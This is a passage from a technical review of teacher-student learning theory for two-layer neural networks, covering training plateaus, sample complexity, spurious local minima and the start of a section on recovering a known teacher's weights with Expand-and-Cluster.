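+ Σ aₘ*aₙ* arcsin(Tₘₙ / √((1 + Tₘₘ)(1 + Tₙₙ)))

− 2 Σ aₖaₘ* arcsin(Rₖₘ / √((1 + Qₖₖ)(1 + Tₘₘ))) ].

Each sum runs over all pairs of units, and the first two include the pairing of a unit with itself.

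### A plateau with a low error

Take a teacher with two orthogonal units, each with a self-overlap of 1, and a student with two units. All output weights are fixed at 1. When the learning rate is small, training soon brings the two student units together, and the equations reach a point where nothing changes. There, every student-student overlap is 1/3 and every student-teacher overlap is 1/√6, or about 0.41. The error formula then has these terms:

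| Pairs | Nonzero terms | Each arcsine | Total inside the brackets |
|--|--|--|--|
| Student-student | 4 | arcsin(1/4) | 4 arcsin(1/4) |
| Teacher-teacher | 2 | arcsin(1/2) = π/6 | π/3 |
| Student-teacher | 4 | arcsin(1/4) | −8 arcsin(1/4) |

The error is therefore

1/3 − (4/π) arcsin(1/4) ≈ 0.0116.

A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1/3, because only the teacher-teacher terms remain. The student's error is 96.5% lower, but it has recovered neither teacher unit. Its two units are identical, and both point midway between the teacher units, at 45 degrees to each. The student also hasn't recovered the teacher's subspace, because its weights span only a line and the teacher's span a plane.

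The error is so low because an erf unit is nearly linear on typical inputs. Linear regression on the same data would explain 3/π, or 95.5%, of the variance of the teacher's output. Activations that are further from linear would leave a larger error. The student's errors grow as inputs move away from typical values. For example, if t₁ = 10 and t₂ = 0, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 2.

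### How the units separate

If the two student units were exactly identical, they would receive identical updates and never separate. Random starting weights prevent this, since their overlaps with the teacher differ by about 1/√d. A student unit that overlaps slightly more with one teacher unit follows that unit's output a little better, so the updates strengthen this overlap and weaken its others. Saad and Solla calculated that, near the plateau of K student and K teacher units, such a difference grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every τ/η examples per input, where

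τ = (π/2K) × (2K − 1)^(1/2) × (2K + 1)^(3/2).

For K = 2, τ is about 15.2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the difference grows by a factor of e every 152 examples per input, which is 1.5 million examples for a network with 10,000 inputs. In that network, a difference that starts at 0.01 takes around 5.6 million examples to reach 0.4, the size of the overlaps. Larger networks start with smaller differences, so the number of examples per input spent on the plateau grows with the logarithm of d.

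To first order, the growing difference leaves the error unchanged, because one overlap increases by as much as the other decreases. The loss curve therefore looks flat while the units are already separating. Specialisation then becomes visible as each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit rises towards 1, its other overlaps fall towards 0, and the error decays exponentially to zero. The student ends with the teacher's parameters, up to the order of the units. Goldt and colleagues give the condition for this fast convergence, which for two units is a learning rate below about 2.3. The plateau only delays learning, unlike the spurious local minima where some students get stuck permanently.

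A larger learning rate shortens the plateau but raises its error, because the student's weights keep a random component outside the teacher's subspace. If the student has fewer units than the teacher, each student unit still specialises to one teacher unit but keeps an overlap of about 1/K with the unmatched teacher units. Saad and Solla found that the final error is proportional to the number of units the student lacks.

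### Students with more units than the teacher

With noise-free labels, an erf student with surplus units can also reach zero error. Noise changes this, because a constant learning rate keeps pushing the weights around after they reach the right region. For a student with L surplus units, label noise of variance Δ and only the input weights in training, Goldt and colleagues calculated a final error of

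(ηΔ/2π) × (L + M/√3)

for small noise and small learning rates. With a two-unit teacher, three surplus units multiply the final error by 3.6. M of the student's units specialise, and the surplus units have nothing left to learn, so they only pick up noise. A lower learning rate reduces the error but requires more data. Even when they set the learning rate to 1/K, the error rose with the student's size before it levelled off.

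Training the output weights as well reverses the effect for erf networks. In one run with a two-unit teacher and a five-unit student, two student units aligned with one teacher unit and three with the other. The output weights in each group added up to roughly the output weight of the matching teacher unit. Such a student averages several noisy estimates of the same teacher unit, so their errors partly cancel. For a teacher with a single unit, the final error is inversely proportional to the student's width K. However, large students could get stuck for a long time with their units divided unevenly among the teacher's.

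In the 2019 experiments with ReLU networks, the final error rose with width when only the input weights were trained and stayed constant when both layers were. The units also did not specialise one to one. Linear networks behaved similarly, and fixing all their output weights at 1/K gave a lower error than training both layers. That solution was also a fixed point of training both layers, but training from small random weights did not reach it. Whether extra width helps therefore depends on the activation and on which weights are trained, even with the same teacher and algorithm.

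### The cost of finding one direction

An erf student begins to improve almost at once, but with some activations the error barely changes until the student has seen a huge number of examples. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) explained when this happens for teachers with a single direction in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*. Suppose teacher and student are each one unit with the same activation, and their weight vectors have the same fixed length, so the overlap R is the cosine of the angle between them.

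One can write the activation as a sum of Hermite polynomials, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is standard normal. If cⱼ² is the variance of the degree-j part, the generalisation error is

c₁²(1 − R) + c₂²(1 − R²) + c₃²(1 − R³) + …

The information exponent k is the lowest degree in the Hermite expansion of σ, not counting the constant. A random student in d dimensions has an overlap R of about 1/√d with the teacher, which is small when d is large. With σ(z) = z³ − 3z, an overlap of 0.1 reduces the error by only 0.1%, so the gradient carries almost no information about the teacher's direction.

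The number of examples follows from a short estimate. Near the start, an update with learning rate η raises R by about ηRᵏ⁻¹/d, ignoring constants. The random part of the update, once the weights return to their fixed length, lowers R by about η²R/d. Progress therefore requires a learning rate below about Rᵏ⁻². At that rate, doubling R takes about

d / (ηRᵏ⁻²) = d / R²⁽ᵏ⁻²⁾ = dᵏ⁻¹

examples when k is at least 3. When k = 2, each doubling costs about d examples, and reaching a sizeable overlap takes about log d doublings.

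| Activation | Information exponent | Examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
|--|--|--|--|
| erf, tanh, ReLU | 1 | d | 1,000 |
| z² | 2 | d log d | 6,900 |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 million |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 1 billion |

These figures ignore constants. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, training fails with far fewer examples and succeeds with more. Once the overlap is sizeable, only about d further examples are needed to bring it close to 1. For any exponent of 2 or more, a large network therefore uses nearly all its data to reach a sizeable overlap.

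The 2020 proofs apply to training with weights of fixed length and a limited learning rate. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved that training without those restrictions needs about as many examples, d^max(k−1, 1) up to logarithmic factors. Their result covers a broad class of networks, including deep ones. While the student's weights barely overlap with the relevant directions, the updates behave like a random walk that favours no direction, so the overlap stays near 1/√d. They also proved that ordinary training of two-layer networks cannot learn certain periodic targets if the number of examples grows only polynomially with d.

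Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) showed in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* that one-pass training on a smoothed loss needs only about d^(k/2) examples. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, that is about 32,000 instead of a million.

### Using an example twice

The information exponent measures how hard a target is to learn for a method that uses each label once and only through its correlation with the input. Transforming the labels first can make the same target much easier. For example, the teacher y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along the teacher's direction, has information exponent 3. Its label exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, so the average of the inputs whose labels exceed 2, about 2.3% of them, points roughly along the teacher's weights. With 1,000-dimensional inputs and 100,000 noise-free examples, the overlap between this average and the teacher is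 typically about 0.96.

The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that for a polynomial of a single direction, it is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. Using an example twice has a similar effect to transforming the labels, so a network doesn't need a separate transformation step. The first update shifts the student's output on that input by an amount that depends on the label, so the second gradient is a nonlinear function of the label.

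*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) trained two-layer networks with this kind of reuse, using a number of examples that depends on the generative exponent. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), using every example twice reduces the requirement to about d^max(p−1, 1) examples, where p is the generative exponent. This is close to linear in d for every polynomial target. Without suitable learning rates and other settings, the requirement again depends on the information exponent.

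Most targets of interest have a generative exponent of at most 2, and *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) describes the exceptions as mostly fine-tuned examples. This kind of reuse doesn't remove the log d factor for even targets, whose exponent stays at 2 under any transformation. However, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) shows that, for quadratic activations, computing each update from the whole dataset needs fewer examples than one-pass training. So a poor result from one-pass training doesn't show that the data are insufficient or that gradient descent in general must fail.

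### Recovering a subspace

With several relevant directions, gradient descent can find their span without finding any of them individually. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved this for targets that are polynomials of degree p in r hidden directions. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Subtract the constant and linear parts of the labels.
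2. Take one large gradient step on the input weights, with weight decay that removes their starting values.
3. Draw new random biases and train only the output weights.

After the second step, each unit's weights are approximately a matrix H times its random starting weights. H is the average, over all inputs, of the target's matrix of second derivatives. The target varies only along the relevant directions, so this product lies in their span. Training therefore recovers the subspace, but each unit's direction within it depends on its random starting weights.

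The procedure needs about d²r + drᵖ examples. For d = 1,000 inputs, r = 3 relevant directions and degree p = 5, that is roughly 3.2 million, ignoring constants. If a new target depends on the same three directions, the learned subspace can be reused, and retraining the output weights takes on the order of 3⁵ = 243 examples, regardless of the number of inputs.

The proof assumes that H has full rank on the relevant subspace. The single-direction target z³ − 3z violates this because its second derivative, 6z, averages to zero. Damian and colleagues also proved a lower bound for methods that rely on noisy correlations with the labels, which suggests that such methods need at least about d^(p/2) examples for some targets of this kind.

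Learning one direction can also help the student find another. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the linear term first leads the student to z₁. Once the student has that direction, the product z₁z₂ looks linear in z₂, so z₂ is easy to find. With z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the student still has to find z₂ and z₃ together. The leap is the largest number of degrees the student has to cover in one such step, so it is 1 for the first target and 2 for the second. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) credits these staircase results to Abbe and colleagues. The leap replaces the information exponent in determining how many samples one-pass training needs.

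### Lazy training

In lazy training, the input weights stay so close to their random starting values that the network acts like a linear regression on fixed features. This happens, for instance, in very wide networks with large starting weights and small learning rates. A student trained this way can still reach low error.

For example, a lazy student of the two-unit erf teacher can learn the teacher's linear part from many more than d examples but far fewer than d². Its error is then about 0.015, close to the 0.0116 of a student on the plateau, although its input weights overlap with the teacher's no more than random weights do. The two students would be hard to tell apart by their errors alone. Lowering the lazy student's error further takes far more data, because the next part of the erf function is cubic, and a lazy student needs on the order of d³ examples to learn it.

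Damian and colleagues report that lazy training generally needs about dᵖ examples for a target of degree p, even if the target depends on only a few directions. For the degree-5 target above, that is 10¹⁵ examples, compared with 3.2 million for the procedure that recovers the subspace. For z³ − 3z with 1,000 inputs, lazy training needs a billion examples, compared with about a million for one-pass training that moves the input weights. Lazy training doesn't need more examples than these methods when the target is linear. Unlike the procedure that recovers the subspace, it also doesn't learn features that can make a later task easier.

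### From the subspace to single units

Recovering the subspace can be a step toward recovering the units. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) analyses teachers that are sums of functions of orthogonal directions. One-pass training first finds the subspace using the quadratic part of the target, then uses the higher-degree parts to separate the directions within it, where there are far fewer dimensions to search. The number of examples needed grows linearly with d, apart from logarithmic factors, even if the higher-degree parts alone would have required many more.

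If the teacher has only a quadratic part, training recovers the subspace spanned by the teacher's weight vectors but not the individual vectors. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) calculates the stages of training for students that average p squared units. First, the student's weights shrink until their self-overlaps equal p/(p + 2). With two units in each network, the mean squared error falls from 2 to 1.5 in this stage, although the student hasn't aligned with the teacher. A long plateau follows, in which each student unit's overlaps with the teacher grow exponentially and independently of the other student units. Extra student units shorten the plateau only modestly, mainly because one of them may start closer to the teacher. Training then ends at whichever of the infinitely many rotated solutions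 is closest to the starting weights.

The gap between the two kinds of recovery is largest when the hidden layer is about as wide as the input. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies one-pass training of a student as wide as its teacher, with random teacher weights and fixed output weights. There are too many overlaps to follow individually, so the paper tracks their distribution. Early in training, the student learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. The error falls, but every overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit stays around 1/√d.

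A sizeable share of the student units specialises only after about

kʳ / (log k)ʳ⁻²

examples, where k is now the hidden width and r is the lowest degree above two in the activation's Hermite expansion. For tanh r is 3, and for ReLU it is 4. With 1,000 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, this gives about 140 million examples for tanh and 21 billion for ReLU, ignoring constants. An ideal learner needs only on the order of a million, the number of weights. A researcher who stopped training a wide tanh student after 10 million examples could therefore see a low error and no matched units, even though nothing had gone wrong. The estimate rests on assumptions about how the overlaps behave, not on a full proof.

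These counts mostly assume unstructured inputs. Zhou and colleagues point to earlier work in which correlations within the data lowered the effective information exponent and sped up learning, but correlations don't always help.

### A convolutional teacher

*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* extends the overlap equations to a convolutional teacher, the kind of network used for image recognition. The input is a row of P positions, like patches of an image, with D features at each, and the row wraps around. The teacher applies one set of weights, called a kernel, to a few neighbouring positions at a time and sums the erf outputs over all positions. A convolutional student also uses one kernel everywhere, while a locally connected student has a separate kernel for each position and must learn from data to make them all the same.

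If different positions are uncorrelated and the students start with the same overlaps, they go through exactly the same sequence of errors, but the locally connected student needs P times as many examples. This is because the shared kernel gets gradient contributions from all P positions of every input, while each separate kernel gets one from only a single position. Mori and Weber derived this from the equations for any learning rate, and simulations with 1,000 features per position agreed with it.

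The number of examples needed for specialisation also depends on the size of the student's kernel. It is proportional to D if the kernel covers as many positions as the teacher's and, according to numerical solutions of the equations, to D log D if it covers more. The larger kernel needs more examples because it adds an ambiguity in the parameters. For example, a student kernel that covers three positions can represent a teacher kernel that covers one by placing it on the left, in the middle or on the right, and all three choices compute the same function. Training first reaches a compromise that is symmetric between left and right, and stays on a plateau until small random differences grow large enough to break the symmetry. In very large networks, training then ended at the left or right version and never at the middle one.

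Correlations between positions reduce the advantage of sharing a kernel. With noisy labels and a small learning rate, the convolutional student's final error grows with the correlation, while the locally connected student's doesn't change. For six positions, a correlation of 0.5 and a teacher of unit scale, the convolutional student's final error is about 3.2 times as large. The convolutional student uses the same kernel at every position, so its mistakes add up when the inputs are correlated, whereas the mistakes of separate kernels are independent. With the best constant learning rate for each student and training length, the locally connected student had the lower error after short training, and the convolutional student had the lower error after long training.

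## Loss-landscape proofs and repeated training runs: why students miss the teacher

A student on a plateau eventually leaves it, but some students stop improving permanently before they reach the teacher, even though they have enough units to copy it. They end at a spurious local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve although a better setting exists. Proofs can establish that such minima exist, and repeated training from random starts shows how often students reach them. Most of the proofs below assume unlimited data, so the failures they describe don't come from a shortage of examples.

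### Orthogonal ReLU teachers

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a very simple case. The teacher and student are both sums of ReLU units without biases, with all output weights fixed at 1. The teacher has k units whose weight vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and the inputs are standard normal. Safran and Shamir proved that spurious local minima exist when the student also has k units, for every k from 6 to 20.

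The proof starts with an ordinary training run that got stuck. At the point where it stopped, a computer establishes three bounds with exact arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors. The slope of the loss is at most ε, its curvature is at least λ in every direction, and the curvature changes at a rate of at most B. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

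If ε is tiny, this is positive for a suitable small t, so the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself. The sphere must therefore contain a local minimum. For six units, that minimum lies within about 10⁻⁷ of the point where training stopped and has a loss of about 0.025, so it cannot be the perfect solution.

At this minimum, five of the six student units point within about 18 degrees of five different teacher units. The sixth points about 140 degrees away from the remaining teacher unit, so it is closer to the opposite direction than to the right one. The reason it can stay there is that

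σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The second term is the same for z and −z, so a unit that points backwards produces the correct bend, but its linear part has the wrong sign. The other five units compensate by tilting towards the missing direction. The linear part of a network's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, which is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the teacher and about (0.94, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01, 1.01) for the student. The student's average squared error is only about 2.5% of the variance of the teacher's output.

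Safran and Shamir also trained 1,000 students from random starts for each combination of widths up to 20. The table gives the percentage that ended at a confirmed spurious minimum:

| Teacher units | Student of the same width | Student with one extra unit |
|--|--|--|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
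| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

The experiments revealed no spurious minima when the teacher had fewer than six units. They also revealed none when the student had at least two more units than the teacher, though they included no student wider than 20 units.

### What an extra unit removes

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, sorted the bad minima into families using the overlap equations for this problem. Each family has a certain number of student units that point away from their teacher units, and its own level of error. For a 17-unit teacher, they followed 10,000 random starts to the end of training:

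| Units pointing the wrong way | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0 (teacher recovered) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminates the minima with a single reversed unit. Minima with two or more reversed units can still exist, but Huang and colleagues found that these are new arrangements involving the extra unit, not old minima with an idle unit added. This finding qualifies a 2021 proof by Safran and others that splitting a unit in two can turn a minimum into a saddle, a point where the slope is zero but some direction still leads downhill.

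The exact success rates are less certain than the trend. With one extra unit, about 79% of Safran and Shamir's students avoided a confirmed bad minimum, while 59% recovered the teacher here, and the two studies drew their starting weights differently. In a comparison of training methods, Huang and colleagues report a success rate of only 77.5% for gradient descent with two extra units, and 99.5% when training also changes the output weights.

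### Counting minima and saddles

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain the benefit of width by counting critical points, where the gradient is zero. Suppose a student smaller than the teacher has reached a critical point. Replacing one of its units with two copies that split the original output weight doesn't change the function. Each copy's gradient is a multiple of the original unit's gradient, so it is also zero. Every critical point of a small network therefore gives rise to families of critical points in larger ones.

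The number of families that a critical point with r units produces in a network of m units is the number of ways to assign the m units to the r originals so that each original gets at least one:

G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)ʳ⁻ⁱ · C(r, i) · iᵐ, with i running from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from r. The perfect solutions, which the catalogue of exact solutions lists, also form families. With two teacher units and three student units, for instance, there are six families in which one teacher unit has two copies and six in which the third student unit has an output weight of zero. Şimşek and colleagues call the total T, so T(2, 3) = 12.

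If the teacher has 30 units, a student of the same width has 30! perfect solutions, one for each order of the units. Each critical point of a 29-unit network produces 14.5 times as many families of critical points in that student. With one extra student unit, the ratio falls to about 6.6. With 300 student units, smaller networks of all sizes together produce fewer than 1 family for every 25,000 families of perfect solutions, provided that the smaller networks don't have too many distinct critical points of their own. According to Sandbrink and colleagues, the two kinds of family are equally numerous when the student has about 1.5 times as many units as the teacher.

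In experiments by Şimşek and colleagues, a five-unit student of a four-unit teacher reached zero error from only some of 50 random starts, while a 45-unit student did so consistently. In networks with several hidden layers of equal width, the ratio of bad families to good ones is raised to the power of the number of hidden layers, so if bad families outnumber good ones with one layer, they do so by far more with three.

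The counting argument makes it plausible that width helps, but it doesn't give a success rate because it doesn't measure how many starting points lead to each family of critical points. It also covers only critical points that come from copying units and assumes smooth activations, so it excludes the ReLU minima above. Many of the points it counts are saddles, which may slow training without stopping it permanently.

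### Students with too few units

The critical points in this count come from networks smaller than the teacher, which can't match it. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023), in *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, studied what such students learn. Their teacher has k erf units with orthonormal weight vectors and output weights of 1. The student has n < k units and also learns its output weights.

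A student unit can copy one teacher unit or stand in for a group of them. For a group of ℓ units, the best single replacement points along the average of their weight vectors, and its average squared error works out to

ℓ/3 − (2ℓ²/π) · arcsin(1/(2ℓ)).

When one student unit averages ℓ teacher units, the error is zero for ℓ = 1, about 0.023 for ℓ = 2 and about 0.041 for ℓ = 3. A two-unit student of a four-unit teacher could average the teacher units in pairs, for a total error of 0.046, or copy one and average the other three, for a lower error of 0.041. Şimşek and colleagues proved that, for a student with n units, the best of all such arrangements has n − 1 units that each copy a teacher unit and one that averages the rest.

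In the experiments, gradient descent always found this arrangement when n was below about 0.46k. Above about 0.6k, each student unit settled close to a different teacher unit, and no student unit matched the remaining teacher units. Between the two thresholds, the result depended on the starting weights. ReLU students behaved similarly, though their units were only approximate copies.

With 10 teacher units and four student units, three student units each copy one teacher unit and the fourth averages the other seven. The student's error is about 0.103, or 3% of the variance of the teacher's output, even though it recovers only three of the teacher's units. Even a single unit averaging all 10 would have an error of only 4.5% of the variance, because erf is nearly linear on typical inputs.

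### A teacher that extra width does not fix

Extra width can't rule out bad minima for every teacher. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, constructed a ReLU teacher with two inputs and three units, without biases, that has a spurious local minimum at every student width from three upwards. Its weight vectors have length one and its output weights are 1. For a three-unit student, the minimum looks like this:

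| Teacher unit's direction | Student unit's direction | Difference | Size of the student unit |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0° | 190° | 170° | 1.39 |
| 150° | 320° | 170° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 65° | 175° | 0.60 |

Every student unit's weight vector points almost exactly opposite to a teacher unit's, so each student unit has nearly the right fold but is active on the wrong side. Training has adjusted the sizes of the student units (output weight times the length of the weight vector) so that the linear parts of the two networks almost agree. The sum of the weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, is about (−0.37, −0.37) for the teacher and (−0.35, −0.34) for the student. The student's error is about 1.7% of the variance of the teacher's output, although no teacher unit has a matching student unit.

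Zimmermann and colleagues extended the minimum to wider students by splitting the third student unit into several copies whose sizes add up to 0.60. If the copies turn slightly away from each other, the loss rises because of the way the remaining error curves around that unit's direction, so the point remains a minimum however many copies there are. They also proved that, at any critical point, a plain student with two inputs and positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. Such a student with 1,000 units, stuck on this three-unit teacher, therefore uses at most six directions.

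The result is consistent with the experiments in which two extra units nearly always sufficed, because it concerns a different teacher and shows that a bad minimum exists, not how often training reaches it. A wide student may rarely end at that minimum, but its existence rules out any general theorem that enough width removes every spurious minimum for all ReLU teachers.

Adding a linear skip connection to the student, which adds a learned term b·x to its output, can remove local minima with nonzero error. Zimmermann and colleagues considered teachers with positive output weights and weight vectors that lie in a plane. They proved that if the student has a skip connection and at least as many units as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero error. The input space can have any dimension, and the teacher may also have a skip connection.

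This works because σ(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Without a skip, the loss is the error in the |z|/2 parts plus one eighth of the squared distance between the sums of the student's and teacher's weight vectors. With a skip, b can cancel the linear error, leaving only the |z|/2 parts. For these, only the line along which a unit points matters. The proof shows that at a spurious minimum, every gap between neighbouring student lines would have to contain a teacher line, and no two student units could share a line. A student wider than the teacher can't satisfy both conditions. For a student of equal width, student and teacher lines would have to alternate, and the proof constructs a direction in which the loss still falls. Zimmermann and colleagues found much of the argument with AI and checked it in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

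The theorem guarantees that the student's function matches the teacher's, but the skip connection makes the units harder to identify. Because σ(z) = σ(−z) + z, a student with a skip can reach zero error with every unit reversed, as long as b supplies the missing linear term. The three-unit student was stuck because its units pointed the wrong way, which no longer rules out zero error when there is a skip.

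The result assumes normally distributed inputs and one hidden layer. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that it also holds when the teacher's weight vectors don't lie in a plane. For finite data, they could rule out only minima that remain the lowest point within a fixed distance.

### The right subspace with the wrong units

The same paper proves that a student stuck at a local minimum can still succeed at subspace learning. At every local minimum where the student's output weights are non-negative, the weight vector of every student unit that contributes to the output lies in the subspace spanned by the teacher's weight vectors. This holds for ReLU students without biases, with or without a skip connection, in any input dimension, and doesn't require the teacher's weight vectors to lie in a plane.

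Suppose, for contradiction, that some of the student's weight vectors have components outside this subspace. Reflecting an input across the subspace leaves the teacher's output unchanged. The student's output is a sum of convex functions, so its average over an input and its reflection is at least its output at their midpoint, which lies in the subspace. The components outside the subspace therefore add to the average size of the student's outputs. But Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, at a local minimum, this size would have to be insensitive to stretching those components.

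The theorem applies to the six-unit minimum of Safran and Shamir. If that teacher has 100 inputs instead of six, the minimum still exists. The student's six weight vectors are linearly independent and lie in the teacher's six-dimensional subspace, so they span it. The student has therefore found the right subspace of the 100-dimensional input space, but one of its units points the wrong way and the other five are off by 18 degrees. On an input of length 10 along the missed teacher unit, the teacher outputs 10 and the student outputs 15.4. On the opposite input, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 6.0.

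Feature learning, meaning finding the relevant directions, can therefore succeed even when parameter recovery fails permanently. The guarantee is that the student's weights lie inside the relevant subspace. This is weaker than subspace recovery because the weights may not span the whole subspace. The guarantee also depends on the signs of the output weights.

### Similar and dissimilar teachers

Teachers need not be orthogonal. Sandbrink and colleagues compared three distributions of teachers. The *maximally dissimilar* teachers have weight vectors spread as evenly as possible over all directions, and half of their output weights are +1 and half are −1. The *standard* teachers have normally distributed input weights and no biases. In the *minimally dissimilar* teachers, all weight vectors lie within 22.5 degrees of a common direction, all output weights are +1, and the biases are evenly spaced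 between −0.5 and 0.5.

Each student had as many units as its teacher and trained on 10,000 normally distributed inputs. The table gives the percentage of completed ReLU runs that reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁸. The other runs had far higher losses, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

| Teacher units | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
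| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |

The same order held in most settings with tanh and with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. In the softplus setting with eight units and two inputs, none of the 1,500 students matched a minimally dissimilar teacher. With 16 ReLU units, most runs didn't finish in the time allowed, and success rates among the rest were between 1% and 10%.

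Failed runs ended in one of two kinds of minimum. In an out-of-bounds minimum, at least one student unit's fold lies beyond all the training inputs. The unit is either off on every input, so it gets no gradient, or on for every input, so it contributes only a linear function. In an interior minimum, every fold still passes through the data, but the units have settled in a bad arrangement. Minimally dissimilar teachers mostly produced more out-of-bounds minima, and maximally dissimilar teachers more interior ones.

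### Why theory and experiment seem to clash

Sandbrink and colleagues also calculated the loss landscape for two-unit teachers without biases, assuming infinite data and output weights that always take their best values. When both teacher output weights have the same sign, they found no bad minima at any of the 16 angles they tested between the two units. When the signs differ, there are bad minima in which both student units align with the same teacher unit and leave the other unmatched. In practice, however, the minimally dissimilar teachers are the hardest, even though their output weights all have the same sign.

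The calculation leaves out the main way students of same-sign teachers fail, which is that units go out of bounds. Normal inputs have no outer limit, so with infinite data every fold has inputs on both sides and this cannot happen. In the corresponding calculation for a single unit with a bias, the student's fold sometimes moved far from the centre before returning to the right place. A sample of 10,000 inputs in two dimensions usually extends only about 4.3 from the centre, so a fold that moves farther out may never return.

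The result also depends on the assumption about output weights. A student unit whose output weight starts with the wrong sign subtracts where it should add. If output weights adjust instantly, the sign flips immediately. In ordinary training, the unit can reduce its error sooner by turning away or by shifting its bias until it is off on all the data. In the single-unit experiments, students that started with the wrong sign never succeeded, whatever their starting angle. For a ReLU unit with output weight a, input weights w and bias b, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − ‖w‖² − b² constant. This quantity started at zero in those experiments, so the output weight could reach zero only if w and b did too, and it could never change sign.

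If all the teacher's output weights are positive, every student unit that starts with a negative one has this problem. If the teacher has output weights of both signs, such a unit can still find a teacher unit to match. But the signs are only part of the explanation. Sandbrink and colleagues also trained students on spread-out teachers with equal signs and on bunched teachers with mixed signs, and both were only slightly easier than the minimally dissimilar teachers. Same-sign teachers consistently led to out-of-bounds units, and mixed-sign teachers to interior minima. High success rates required both varied directions and varied signs.

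Based on this diagnosis, Sandbrink and colleagues tried to make real training more like the idealised calculation by raising the learning rate of the output weights and lowering that of the hidden biases, for example by a factor of ten each. Fewer units went out of bounds, and success rates rose for all three kinds of teacher. Raising the bias learning rate had the opposite effect, and switching from gradient descent to Adam didn't help. The remedy mainly helps training avoid out-of-bounds minima, so runs can still end in interior ones.

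### What random Gaussian teachers hide

Most theoretical work draws the teacher's weights from a normal distribution, as in the standard teachers above. With eight units and two inputs, the success rate was 27% for these teachers, 50% for spread-out ones and 8% for bunched ones, so an average over random teachers is a poor estimate for either of the other two kinds. Individual teachers within each distribution also varied widely in difficulty.

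The problem is worse when the input has many dimensions. Two random weight vectors in 1,000 dimensions typically meet at an angle within about two degrees of 90, so testing a hundred random teachers with equal output weights is in effect testing one orthogonal teacher a hundred times. Safran and Shamir used this to show that nearly all random teachers with 6 to 20 units have spurious minima when the input dimension is large enough. Random teachers can therefore be hard to learn, but a sample of them will almost never include one with two similar units.

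Standard teachers also have no biases, so all their folds pass through the centre of the data and each unit is active on about half of the inputs. Experiments with these teachers can't show how well a student learns a teacher unit that is active on only a few examples.

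## Experiments that try to recover the weights of a known network

Students wider than the teacher get stuck less often than students of the same size, and a wide student that matches the teacher exactly must contain all the teacher's units, or at least their folds. Several groups have used these two facts to work back from a teacher's outputs to its weights. In their experiments, the method can only query the teacher, meaning that it gets the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs. The researchers, who know the teacher's parameters, then compare the recovered weights with the true ones.

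### How Expand-and-Cluster works

In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli and colleagues train several students with more units than the teacher and keep the weight vectors that recur across them. Copies of the teacher's units have to appear in every student that matches the teacher perfectly, while a surplus unit can have almost any weights and so usually differs from one training run to the next.

To choose a width, the experimenters briefly train wider and wider students until the loss gets close to zero. They then train N students of that width, usually 10 to 50, on the same queries from different random starts. The students learn to match the teacher's raw outputs, before any conversion into class probabilities.

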